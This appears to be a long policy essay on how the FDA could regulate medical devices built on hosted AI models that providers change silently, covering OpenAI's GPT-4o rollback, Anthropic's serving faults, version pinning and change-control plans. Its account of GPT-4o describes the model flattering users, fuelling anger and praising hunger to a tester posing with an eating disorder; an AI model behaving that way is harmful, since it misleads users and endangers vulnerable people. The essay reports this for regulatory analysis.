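For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. To guard against this kind of problem, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the combined effects of the changes in a PCCP.

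The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on the company's standard test questions, especially those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it compared with those who kept the old one. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

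OpenAI released an update with good figures even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had three versions of GPT-4o's behaviour within a week.

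OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which raised concerns about mental health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement. It replied with phrases praising hunger. OpenAI wrote in its first post on the subject that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them received harmful advice.

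OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected users to notice little difference, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce later updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to list their known limitations. It also promised to add a test for sycophancy, let some users try certain versions early, and treat problems with personality or reliability as grounds to stop a release even when the metrics looked good.

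The last promise would give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt must be to stop a release. In an FDA modification protocol, the company sets the acceptance criteria before the new version exists, so it does not have to decide what should stop a release when it is keen to ship.

### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI knew that it had released a new version. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic damaged some of Claude's answers without meaning to change the model, and took weeks to find out why. It traced the problem to three separate faults, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

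From August 5, Anthropic's routing system mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its machines greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The risk also depended on where customers bought access. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

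Starting August 25, a wrong setting on some servers caused a separate fault. When the model chose its next word, the setting sometimes gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code.

The remaining fault also affected the choice of words. Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find the most likely next words quickly, but an error in a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) sometimes made the shortcut drop the most likely word, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide this error. When its engineers rewrote the code in August and removed the workaround, the error began to affect Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to other models.

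Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations had missed these faults. The tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find and reproduce bad replies. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

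The early routing fault was also rare enough for an ordinary test to miss. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a test of 100 questions has about a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for simply relying more on evaluations. He saw no sign of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

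Customers waited more than a month for an explanation. On September 9, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that two faults had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and some Haiku 3.5 requests. It credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the faults. It published the 16% figure on September 17.

A device maker could not have avoided these faults by requesting a fixed snapshot, because they occurred in routing and word selection, which Anthropic's promise to keep a named version unchanged does not cover.

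### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another account of unexplained complaints, this time about Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used. Anthropic again found three causes, which it set out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All of them lay in the product around the model:

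- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results at the medium setting, but it judged the extra speed worth it.
- On March 26 it tried to reduce costs by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself.
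- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. This made its programming worse.

Anthropic told users about the new default in a message within the program, so that change was not silent. Users could return to the high setting, but most did not. Anthropic writes in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models, although here it had knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in return for speed. A provider and its customers can disagree about whether this trade is an improvement, and a medical device maker might well prefer to wait for the better answer.

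The system prompt change is the most instructive because the loss was measurable from the start, but Anthropic had not run the test that would have revealed it. Anthropic tested the new line for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider range of tests. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

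The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their sessions. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt.

Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions and that security specialists were warning about dangerously poor code. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had declined to answer specific questions from Fortune on the record nine days before it published its explanation.

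The changes did not affect companies that sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, because those companies wrote their own instructions and chose their own settings. They did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build products. A device maker that relies on a provider's toolkit as well as its model therefore has another set of possible changes to watch.

### How common silent updates are, and how much harm they do

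The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic later explained in detail lasted between a few days and five weeks:

| Change | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 24–29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to wrong servers | August 5–September 4, 2025 | 30 days |
| Sonnet 4 corrupted text | August 25–September 2, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code default reasoning | March 4–April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
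| Claude Code deleted reasoning | March 26–April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code shorter replies | April 16–20, 2026 | 4 days |

A device maker that retested its product every three months could have missed all six changes. Anthropic explained the new reasoning default when it was introduced. If the other five changes affected patients, they would have begun to do so before the provider explained them.

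These cases set only a minimum for how often models change. They became public because users complained and the provider chose to investigate and publish its findings. Chinese characters in an English answer are easy to report, but a model that mentions a rare diagnosis slightly less often would probably attract no complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic also published unusually full accounts, so a more secretive provider could have just as many faults yet appear more reliable.

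Users may also complain that a model has got worse when its weights haven't changed. Willison suspected in 2023 that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. The Decoder noted in its report on Claude Code that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often the surrounding tools or infrastructure. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to estimate how often providers change the weights.

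There is even less evidence on harm. The published accounts describe bad advice, broken code and lost customers, but none reports a patient injury. However, Anthropic, which counted the requests and users affected by its 2025 faults, did not follow up on what people did with the answers. The accounts also do not show how many medical products, if any, were using the affected models at the time.

Improvements are even less likely to become known, since few users complain when a product gets better. They still matter to a device maker, because under the FDA's guidance a significant improvement can require a new submission, as a decline can.

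## Who controls the change when a device is built on a hosted model

When IMVARIA updated Fibresolve, it wrote the new software, tested it against the old version and chose when to release it. A device maker that builds on a hosted model may control none of those steps. The FDA raised this problem with its outside advisers in 2024 and has not yet settled how to deal with it.

### What the FDA heard from its advisers

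The Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative AI devices. The FDA asked the committee what information the agency needed from device makers, given that foundation models change over time and their training data may be largely unknown. It also asked how to monitor a device that sends queries to consumer AI services.

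According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), committee members wanted a marketing submission to describe the foundation model's guardrails, its known ways of failing, and whether it was "locked". They accepted that a device maker using another company's model might struggle to supply some evidence, such as how often the model invents facts, and thought monitoring after release would be particularly important in that case. They also saw PCCPs as a useful framework for monitoring.

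Most of this advice concerns what the maker knows about the model when applying to FDA. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, came closer to addressing later changes. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) records Dreyer's suggestion to track the device's performance and separately validate any change in the underlying foundation model. Such validation is possible only if the provider announces the change or someone else notices it.

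The problem was still hypothetical then. Paulsen told the same meeting that the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices and that none used generative AI.

The committee met again on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. FDA noted in its briefing, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), that such products rely on foundation models that are "intended to change rapidly over time". One participant asked the public speakers how often a maker should revalidate a system that changes continuously.

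None of the replies in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives an interval. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health wanted independent organisations to share the monitoring. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine possible drift before authorising a device, and feared that companies would use the authorisation to defend themselves when patients sought compensation. If a hosted model has changed since the device was authorised, the company could be citing the authorisation of a version that its patients no longer use.

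### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the FDA's web page for it. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. The public submitted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

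The law firm Covington & Burling thinks formal guidance could take months or years. It notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that after the 2019 discussion paper, the FDA authorised its first PCCPs well before it had written guidance on them. The first working rules for hosted models may likewise come from decisions on individual products.

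The FDA says the device maker must evaluate the finished device. Under the paper's approach, the maker would test the product as people will use it, with its prompts and filters in place, instead of relying on tests of the foundation model alone. This makes the maker responsible for the evidence without giving it control over the model.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the sources of change that the FDA has in mind: the maker may update or retrain its software, the model may continue to evolve, or another company may update the foundation model. Under the range of controls the FDA is considering, the maker might only have to record some changes in its own quality system, but might need FDA authorisation before making others. The FDA mentions the PCCP as one way to handle changes that the maker can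 anticipate.

Two of the FDA's questions concern this range. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises question 22 as being about which changes makers can handle within their quality systems. Question 24 is about how makers should detect and evaluate updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model. Covington notes that the FDA suggests contracts and technical controls as possible means.

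The strictest control in the range, advance authorisation by the FDA, works only if the device maker can hold a change back. If the model provider has already made the update, the device maker can only keep using the changed model while it investigates or take the product out of use.

The FDA also describes re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats the tests from its original application after a change and compares the results. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty at authorisation if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The consultancy Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release measures a single model version, frozen months before launch. The argument is stronger for a hosted model, since the provider may retire the tested version soon after the study ends.

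However, monitoring finds a fault only after the device has started giving faulty answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has accepted this kind of tradeoff in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also sees a gap in the quality rules, which require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, because a generative AI device can drift without a distinct design change.

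### Changes the maker schedules and changes it discovers

Suppose the maker of the diagnosis tool in the first section requests a dated snapshot, and the provider then releases a newer one. The maker connects a test copy of its product to the new snapshot and runs both versions on the same cases. While it does, doctors still get answers from the old snapshot. If the new one misses a pass mark, the maker keeps using the old one.

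The provider created the new model, but the device maker decides whether it becomes part of the device. The FDA's PCCP guidance allows for something similar, because it lists compatibility with updated operating systems and cloud infrastructure among the changes that may suit a plan. Other companies usually write that software too. The first condition, that the holder of the plan makes the change, is therefore met when a maker moves to a snapshot it has chosen and tested. A plan may still be unable to describe a model that does not yet exist.

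A modification protocol requires the maker to test a change and accept it before releasing it. But the provider releases the change first if the maker requests a general model name and the provider points that name to a new version, or if the provider alters a safety filter or router while the model snapshot stays fixed. In either case, the maker may test the change later or not at all.

Like the protocol, the 510(k) regulation is based on the assumption that a maker knows about a change in advance. It requires a new submission for a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, and a maker that does not know a change is coming cannot file before it happens.

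A maker that finds a fault through later testing cannot take back answers that doctors have already received. If the diagnosis tool had sent 1,000 requests a day to Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, and Anthropic had misrouted 0.8% of them between August 5 and August 29, about 190 answers would have come from servers set up for a different version. Even if the maker had tested its product on August 29 and found the fault that day, it would still have had to trace those answers without knowing which requests had gone to the wrong servers.

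### Version pinning and retirement

The simplest way to regain control is version pinning, which means requesting a named snapshot of the model instead of its general name. There is a good case that this is enough for most medical devices. A snapshot keeps the weights fixed, and new weights can change a model's behaviour across many tasks, as happened with GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Device makers already depend on cloud computers and operating systems that other companies repair and update, and the FDA does not forbid this.

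The documented incidents partly support that case. A device maker that used a fixed snapshot through the API, with its own prompts and software, would have avoided four of the six changes in the previous section's table: the update that made GPT-4o flatter users in ChatGPT and the three changes to Claude Code. Only the two Sonnet 4 faults would have affected the device, and the misrouting affected very few requests on Amazon Bedrock.

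But pinning did not protect against those two faults, and a fault that affects even a small share of requests can matter a great deal in medicine, depending on what the device does with the answers.

Retirement is a more predictable problem. The table compares how much notice four companies give before retiring a model. The terms listed for Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were published in 2025. Companies revise such terms, so a device maker should check the latest ones.

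| Company | What the customer can pin | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A dated snapshot | Six months for a GPT-5.1 snapshot, announced in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | A named version, with fixed weights and configuration | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft Azure, for OpenAI models | A chosen model version | At least 60 days for versions in general release |
| Amazon Bedrock | A chosen model version | At least six months |

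The length of notice matters because an FDA submission takes time. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5.1 snapshot on April 1, 2027. If moving to another model needed a 510(k), the maker would have to file by January 1 to meet the 90-day rule. That would leave it three months from OpenAI's announcement to choose a replacement, test it and write the application, with no spare time if the FDA's review ran long. With 60 days' notice, the maker could not meet the deadline even if it filed on the first day.

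A PCCP that covered the move would remove that wait, and the maker could use the full notice period for testing. This is probably the most useful thing a PCCP could do for a device on a hosted model. But the maker has to start on the plan before the first retirement notice arrives. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises makers to start planning for a PCCP while they design the product, because the plan has to go in with the original application.

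Retirements also recur. The GPT-5.1 snapshot's name includes the date November 13, 2025, so OpenAI will have offered it for about sixteen and a half months by the time it retires it. If every snapshot lasted that long, a device on sale for ten years would have to change models about seven times. If the maker spent the first nine of those months on testing and FDA review, it could sell the original version for only seven or eight months before the first change.

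Pinning therefore turns most silent updates into changes that the maker can anticipate and test, but the maker can't refuse them indefinitely. If the replacement model fails the maker's tests, the maker has until the pinned model retires to find another one or withdraw the product.

### Supplier controls

The FDA's quality rules cover the parts that device makers buy from other companies. The current rules, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect in February 2026 and incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device companies. The standard requires a maker to choose and monitor its suppliers according to the risk that their products pose to the device. Where applicable, the maker must also have a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a change that affects whether the product meets the agreed requirements. When the maker learns of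 a change, it must work out whether the change affects the device.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with model providers for version control, update notices, audit rights, incident response and plans for interruptions. Innolitics tells device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes without waiting for the FDA.

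The rules apply to the device maker, though, and generally exempt companies that only supply components. A maker of surgical tools can refuse steel from a mill that won't promise notice of changes, because other mills sell the same grade. A small software company has less choice, because few providers offer the strongest models and a medical product may account for a tiny part of their sales. If every provider insists on its standard terms, the maker can record the risk in its files, but doing so won't get it advance notice of model changes.

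A promise of notice also covers only the changes the provider knows about. Anthropic could not have warned anyone on August 5, 2025, that it had begun to misroute requests. For such faults, a promise to report problems quickly and identify the affected requests would be more useful than a promise of advance notice, because the device maker could then tell the affected doctors which answers to check.

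### Release gates and suspension

Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers protect themselves with release gates, which are sets of tests that a model must pass before the deployer's product may use it. A release gate works like the performance tests in a modification protocol, except that the deployer runs it on someone else's model. The deployer can test for failures that matter in its own product and that the provider may never have considered.

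This is sound practice for a move between snapshots, and the maker needs only access to both versions from the provider. But the tests must include enough runs. Chishti and colleagues used at most five. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 5% of the time, five runs will miss the problem about 77% of the time. The maker would need 59 runs of that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Their experiment shows how a gate could work, but it is weak evidence that a gate this small would protect patients.

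Testing a model before the device uses it cannot stop a silent update, because the model's behaviour changes under a name that has already passed the tests. The device maker can repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every night, but they can then detect a change only after it has taken effect.

Once the maker detects that the hosted model has changed, it can suspend the product until it has validated the new version. Hospitals already do something similar. Dreyer told the FDA's advisers that when a change in scanner settings spoils an AI tool's results, clinicians either return to the old settings or stop using the tool for that purpose. With a hosted model, clinicians may be unable to return to the earlier version.

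Suspending the device as soon as the maker notices the change prevents further use of an untested model on patients. The drawbacks depend on the device. A hospital can go a few days without a program that drafts letters, but switching off a sepsis alarm could itself harm patients unless staff have another way to watch for sepsis. Hospitals would also have reason to stop relying on a device that its maker suspended after every odd result.

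A long suspension can also be pointless. If a serving fault required a new 510(k), the maker would wait about three months for clearance of the altered device. The Sonnet 4 routing fault lasted 30 days, so the clearance would have covered behaviour that the provider had already corrected. Requiring FDA authorisation for every change by a provider would therefore work badly for temporary faults, even if it made sense for new weights.

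A better arrangement would be to validate a fallback in advance. Fibresolve already falls back on its older version when some of a patient's data are missing. The maker of the diagnosis tool could get two models from different providers authorised and switch to the second if the first began to fail its tests. It would have to validate and maintain both, and each would have its own retirement date, but a fault in one provider's servers would be unlikely to affect the other's.

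### Running an open-weight model

A device maker can avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the maker runs the model on its own computers, it controls the weights, the numerical precision, the filters and the serving software. It can keep the old version for as long as it likes and test a new one before release. This option restores the first condition most fully.

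The maker takes on the provider's work in exchange. It needs suitable computers and engineers to keep them running, and it has to fix security flaws itself. It can also accidentally introduce the same kinds of fault. The compiler error that affected Claude in 2025 would have been just as harmful on a device maker's own machines, but the maker would know when it had changed the compiler and could test the product first. A maker that pays a cloud company to run the open-weight model gives up part of this control, because the cloud company maintains the serving software.

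A maker that owns a copy of the weights still cannot tell from them what data the developer trained the model on, which was one of the advisory committee's main concerns. A frozen model also goes out of date as medical advice changes. The tests the FDA proposes in its discussion paper cover knowledge of current guidelines, and Innolitics notes that the agency would count false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure. The maker would still have to update the model eventually, but it could wait until a better version was ready and make the change under a PCCP.

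### Giving the language model a smaller role

A device maker can also design its product so that model changes matter less. The FDA cleared one such device, from UpDoc, on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Innolitics describes it as a narrow, clinician-supervised function with a conversational interface around a "deterministic protocol." Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so an update to a language model cannot change its rules.

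A hypothetical blood pressure program shows how the division helps. The patient reports a reading in ordinary speech, and the language model turns it into numbers. Fixed rules approved by doctors then determine whether the dose should change, and the language model explains the decision to the patient. If the provider updates the model, the explanation may become longer or less friendly, but the same reading will still lead to the same dose.

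The design also makes the remaining risk easier to test. Each recording of a patient has one correct reading, so the maker can count the errors before and after an update and set a clear pass mark. For programs that give open-ended advice, which has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians. This is slower and more expensive to repeat every time a model changes.

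Some risk remains where the model passes information to the rules. If an updated model transcribes "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the rules will work as designed but calculate the wrong dose. The maker can reduce this risk by having the program read the number back to the patient and reject impossible values, but a mistake would be just as severe. The FDA's discussion paper ranks advice on adjusting a patient's insulin as high-risk even when the software only provides information.

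A clinician's supervision gives further protection because a doctor may catch an error whatever its cause. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners told the FDA's advisers about a study in which experts reviewed 3,000 radiology reports. According to the FDA's minutes, 4.8% of the AI-written conclusions contained a clinically significant error, and radiologists' editing reduced this to 1% (the minutes also give 0.5%). If an update doubled the AI's errors and radiologists caught the same proportion as before, twice as many would get through.

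One cleared device is a weak precedent, and it is unclear how widely it is used. After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's clearance. The report could still be accurate, because clearance allows a company to sell a device but does not show that it has started selling it. MedTech Dive may also have left UpDoc out because fixed rules make its medical decision.

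The smaller role also limits what the product can do. A patient reporting a blood pressure reading might mention chest pain. The fixed rules don't cover that remark, so the program depends on the language model to recognise an emergency and alert a person. The maker would need to retest that ability after every update, even if the model still read the numbers perfectly.

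## Which provider updates could be described in advance

To get a PCCP, a device maker has to describe its planned changes in advance. A model provider could publish a similar description for its customers, but it would have to decide what to measure the changes against. The FDA measures them against the device's single medical purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about illness.

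### The missing intended use

The case against applying the FDA's approach to providers can be set out in five steps:

1. An FDA plan covers changes to a device with an intended use, and the changes must stay within that use.
2. The intended use determines which patients to include in the tests, which errors matter and where to set the pass marks.
3. A foundation model generally has no medical intended use, and has no single use of any other kind.
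4. One update can therefore help some products and harm others.
5. The provider cannot set a pass mark that suits every product, so it cannot write a plan.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Most people who chat with the model would probably welcome that. But if a hospital product used the model to turn discharge letters into bulleted lists of medicines, the update might make it run the medicines together in a paragraph, which a nurse could misread.

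The last step is weaker, because the device maker does have an intended use and can write tests for it without knowing what the next model will be like. In the FDA's skin-lesion example, the camera specifications can cover even phones that nobody has designed yet. The argument shows that a provider cannot write a plan alone, but a provider and a device maker might still write one together.

A general-purpose model can make a device's intended use unclear. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA describes a hypothetical app that reports known interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency would generally not enforce its device requirements against such a low-risk product. If the app used generative AI, however, it might also advise a patient to take a different combination, which is a treatment recommendation. Similarly, a program that summarises consultations could add a diagnosis that nobody had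 raised. A provider's update could introduce either behaviour without any change to the product's label, so any advance description has to cover what the product must not start doing.

### Limits for a named task

A provider and a device maker could agree on limits for one task, such as summarising clinical notes. They would fix a set of test notes, a method of scoring the summaries and the largest decline in score an update may cause. For example, the new version might have to include at least as many of the patients' allergies as the old one, and add an unsupported diagnosis to no more than one summary in 500. The provider could still change anything else about the model.

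The device maker, a hospital or an independent laboratory could check these limits by running the notes through both versions. The provider would need similar notes to test an update before release. It would have to keep them out of its training data, for the same reason that the FDA asks device makers to keep test data away from their developers.

Providers already sell some products for particular fields. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, lists "healthcare model configurations" that OpenAI introduced in its API on November 24, 2026. The configurations can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. But health care is far broader than an intended use, and the announcement sets no limits on later changes. The index can also change, and newly added studies could alter an answer even if the model stayed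 the same.

Limits on task performance don't cover anything left off the task list. For example, if a patient's notes include a message about suicide, a test of allergies and diagnoses would not show whether the summary still mentions it after an update.

A provider could not solve this by listing every possible task. Suppose it set limits for 20 tasks, and each test had a 5% chance of failing an update that changed nothing. If the tests were independent, such an update would fail at least one of them about 64% of the time. A provider would probably commit to limits for a few common tasks, and the makers of more unusual devices would have to set their own.

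### Published statements of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave in general. A provider could promise that its updated models would still follow such a document, whatever customers used them for.

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec contains a few hard rules that deployers and users cannot override, and a larger number of defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, such as truthfulness, whereas the model can adjust its tone to suit the context.

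Outsiders can check some of this. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible with a few examples. A deployer could run the tests on old and new snapshots of a model. The results might show that the model had stopped following a rule altogether, but with so few examples, the tests would probably miss a failure that occurred one time in fifty.

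The tests could still catch some problems that providers have overlooked. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that, under OpenAI's current Model Spec, a model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants it to. A test of that rule might have caught the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude would be harder to turn into a set of tests than OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude, while the Spec is mainly for people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. It is easier for a tester to decide whether a model broke a rule than whether it showed good character.

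Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's mainline, general-access models. Some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and a model built for medical use could be one of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the technical documents it publishes about its models.

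OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind the Spec, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches a model to give the right answer for the wrong reason. By contrast, a device maker with a predetermined change control plan cannot release a version until it meets the agreed standard.

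The standard also changes. OpenAI revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. In the latest revision, it moved the section on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, but noted Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference.

When training produces behaviour that conflicts with OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI may correct either the model or the Spec. A device maker, by contrast, generally has to apply to the FDA before it can lower the pass mark for its updates. A promise based on the Spec would mean little unless the provider named a dated version and kept testing against it after publishing a newer one.

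Even a fixed version of the Spec would omit much that matters to a device maker. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance in October, so the Spec now has less detailed standards for the length and format of answers. It also covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory and monitoring. Two versions of a model could follow the Spec equally well even if one made more diagnostic errors, because a rule to be truthful does not set an acceptable error rate.

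### Capability thresholds

AI companies also have safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which they set capability thresholds that require new tests or stronger safeguards. A provider could promise not to release an update that crosses one of these thresholds without a new evaluation and a new model name.

That would set an upper limit on what the model could do. The provider would do most of the checking, since the tests can involve dangerous knowledge and unreleased models. Outside evaluators could take part if the provider gave them access, but an ordinary deployer could not repeat the tests.

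These thresholds would miss most of the changes a device maker cares about. They concern severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, so a model could become much worse at reading drug doses without crossing a threshold. A new filter or router might also spoil a product's answers while the underlying model remained just as capable.

The idea of a trigger for new tests is more useful to device makers than the thresholds. To avoid a surprise like the one in the FDA's intensive care example, a device maker could add a test for abilities that its product should not have. The maker of a note summariser, for example, might test it on notes that hint at an undiagnosed illness and count how often the summaries name the illness. If the count rose after an update, the maker would need to consider whether the product's intended use had changed, even if its summaries were otherwise better.

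### Sorting six kinds of update

A provider can declare an update fully if it knows exactly what it will change and how to check the result. If it knows only the general kind of change, it can declare a class of updates and attach tests that each update must pass. The table applies this distinction to six common updates.

| Update | Could the provider declare it in advance? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
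| Lower numerical precision | Yes | The provider knows the exact change and intends the answers to stay the same |
| New refusal rule | Yes, with tests of borderline cases | People write the rule before the model applies it |
| Retrained tone or personality | Only as a class with tests | Training for style can change other behaviour |
| Routing change | Only as a class with tests | The provider can list the possible models but not which one will answer each request |
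| Urgent security fix | No, only the procedure | The provider does not know the flaw in advance |
| New generation of model | Generally no | Nobody knows all its abilities and faults beforehand |

When a provider lowers numerical precision, it knows which number format it will use, on which machines, and from what date. Rounding may still alter some answers, so the device maker needs a test. The test could require the new version to agree with the old one about as often as two runs of the old version agree.

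An exact declaration also makes mistakes easier to find. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, and accidentally shortened Extended too. It corrected the mistake on February 4. If it had declared beforehand that only Standard and Light would change, a customer who noticed shorter thinking on Extended would have known something was wrong.

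A provider can publish a refusal rule before training a model to follow it or turning on a filter. OpenAI has not always published guidance first. It began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant with better responses to emotional distress on October 3, 2025, and added related guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec on October 27.

The wording of a refusal rule doesn't determine how a model will treat borderline cases. If a model started answering every mention of despair with a crisis line number, a device for treating depression might become useless. The device's maker would want to test the new rule on typical conversations before the provider applied it.

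A provider that trains a model to change its tone knows what change it intends, but not every other effect the training will have. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring showed that more of the model's content was being flagged.

A change in tone can also affect a device's medical risk. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers treating a product as riskier when it directs people's actions instead of only informing them. Hall Render explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give clearer answers to people seeking advice. That change could improve a chatbot but push a medical information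 product towards telling patients what to do.

A provider could therefore declare that it will change the style, provided the medical advice stays the same in an agreed set of cases. As in a PCCP, it should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, because these changes are frequent. OpenAI announced five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models between January and May 2026.

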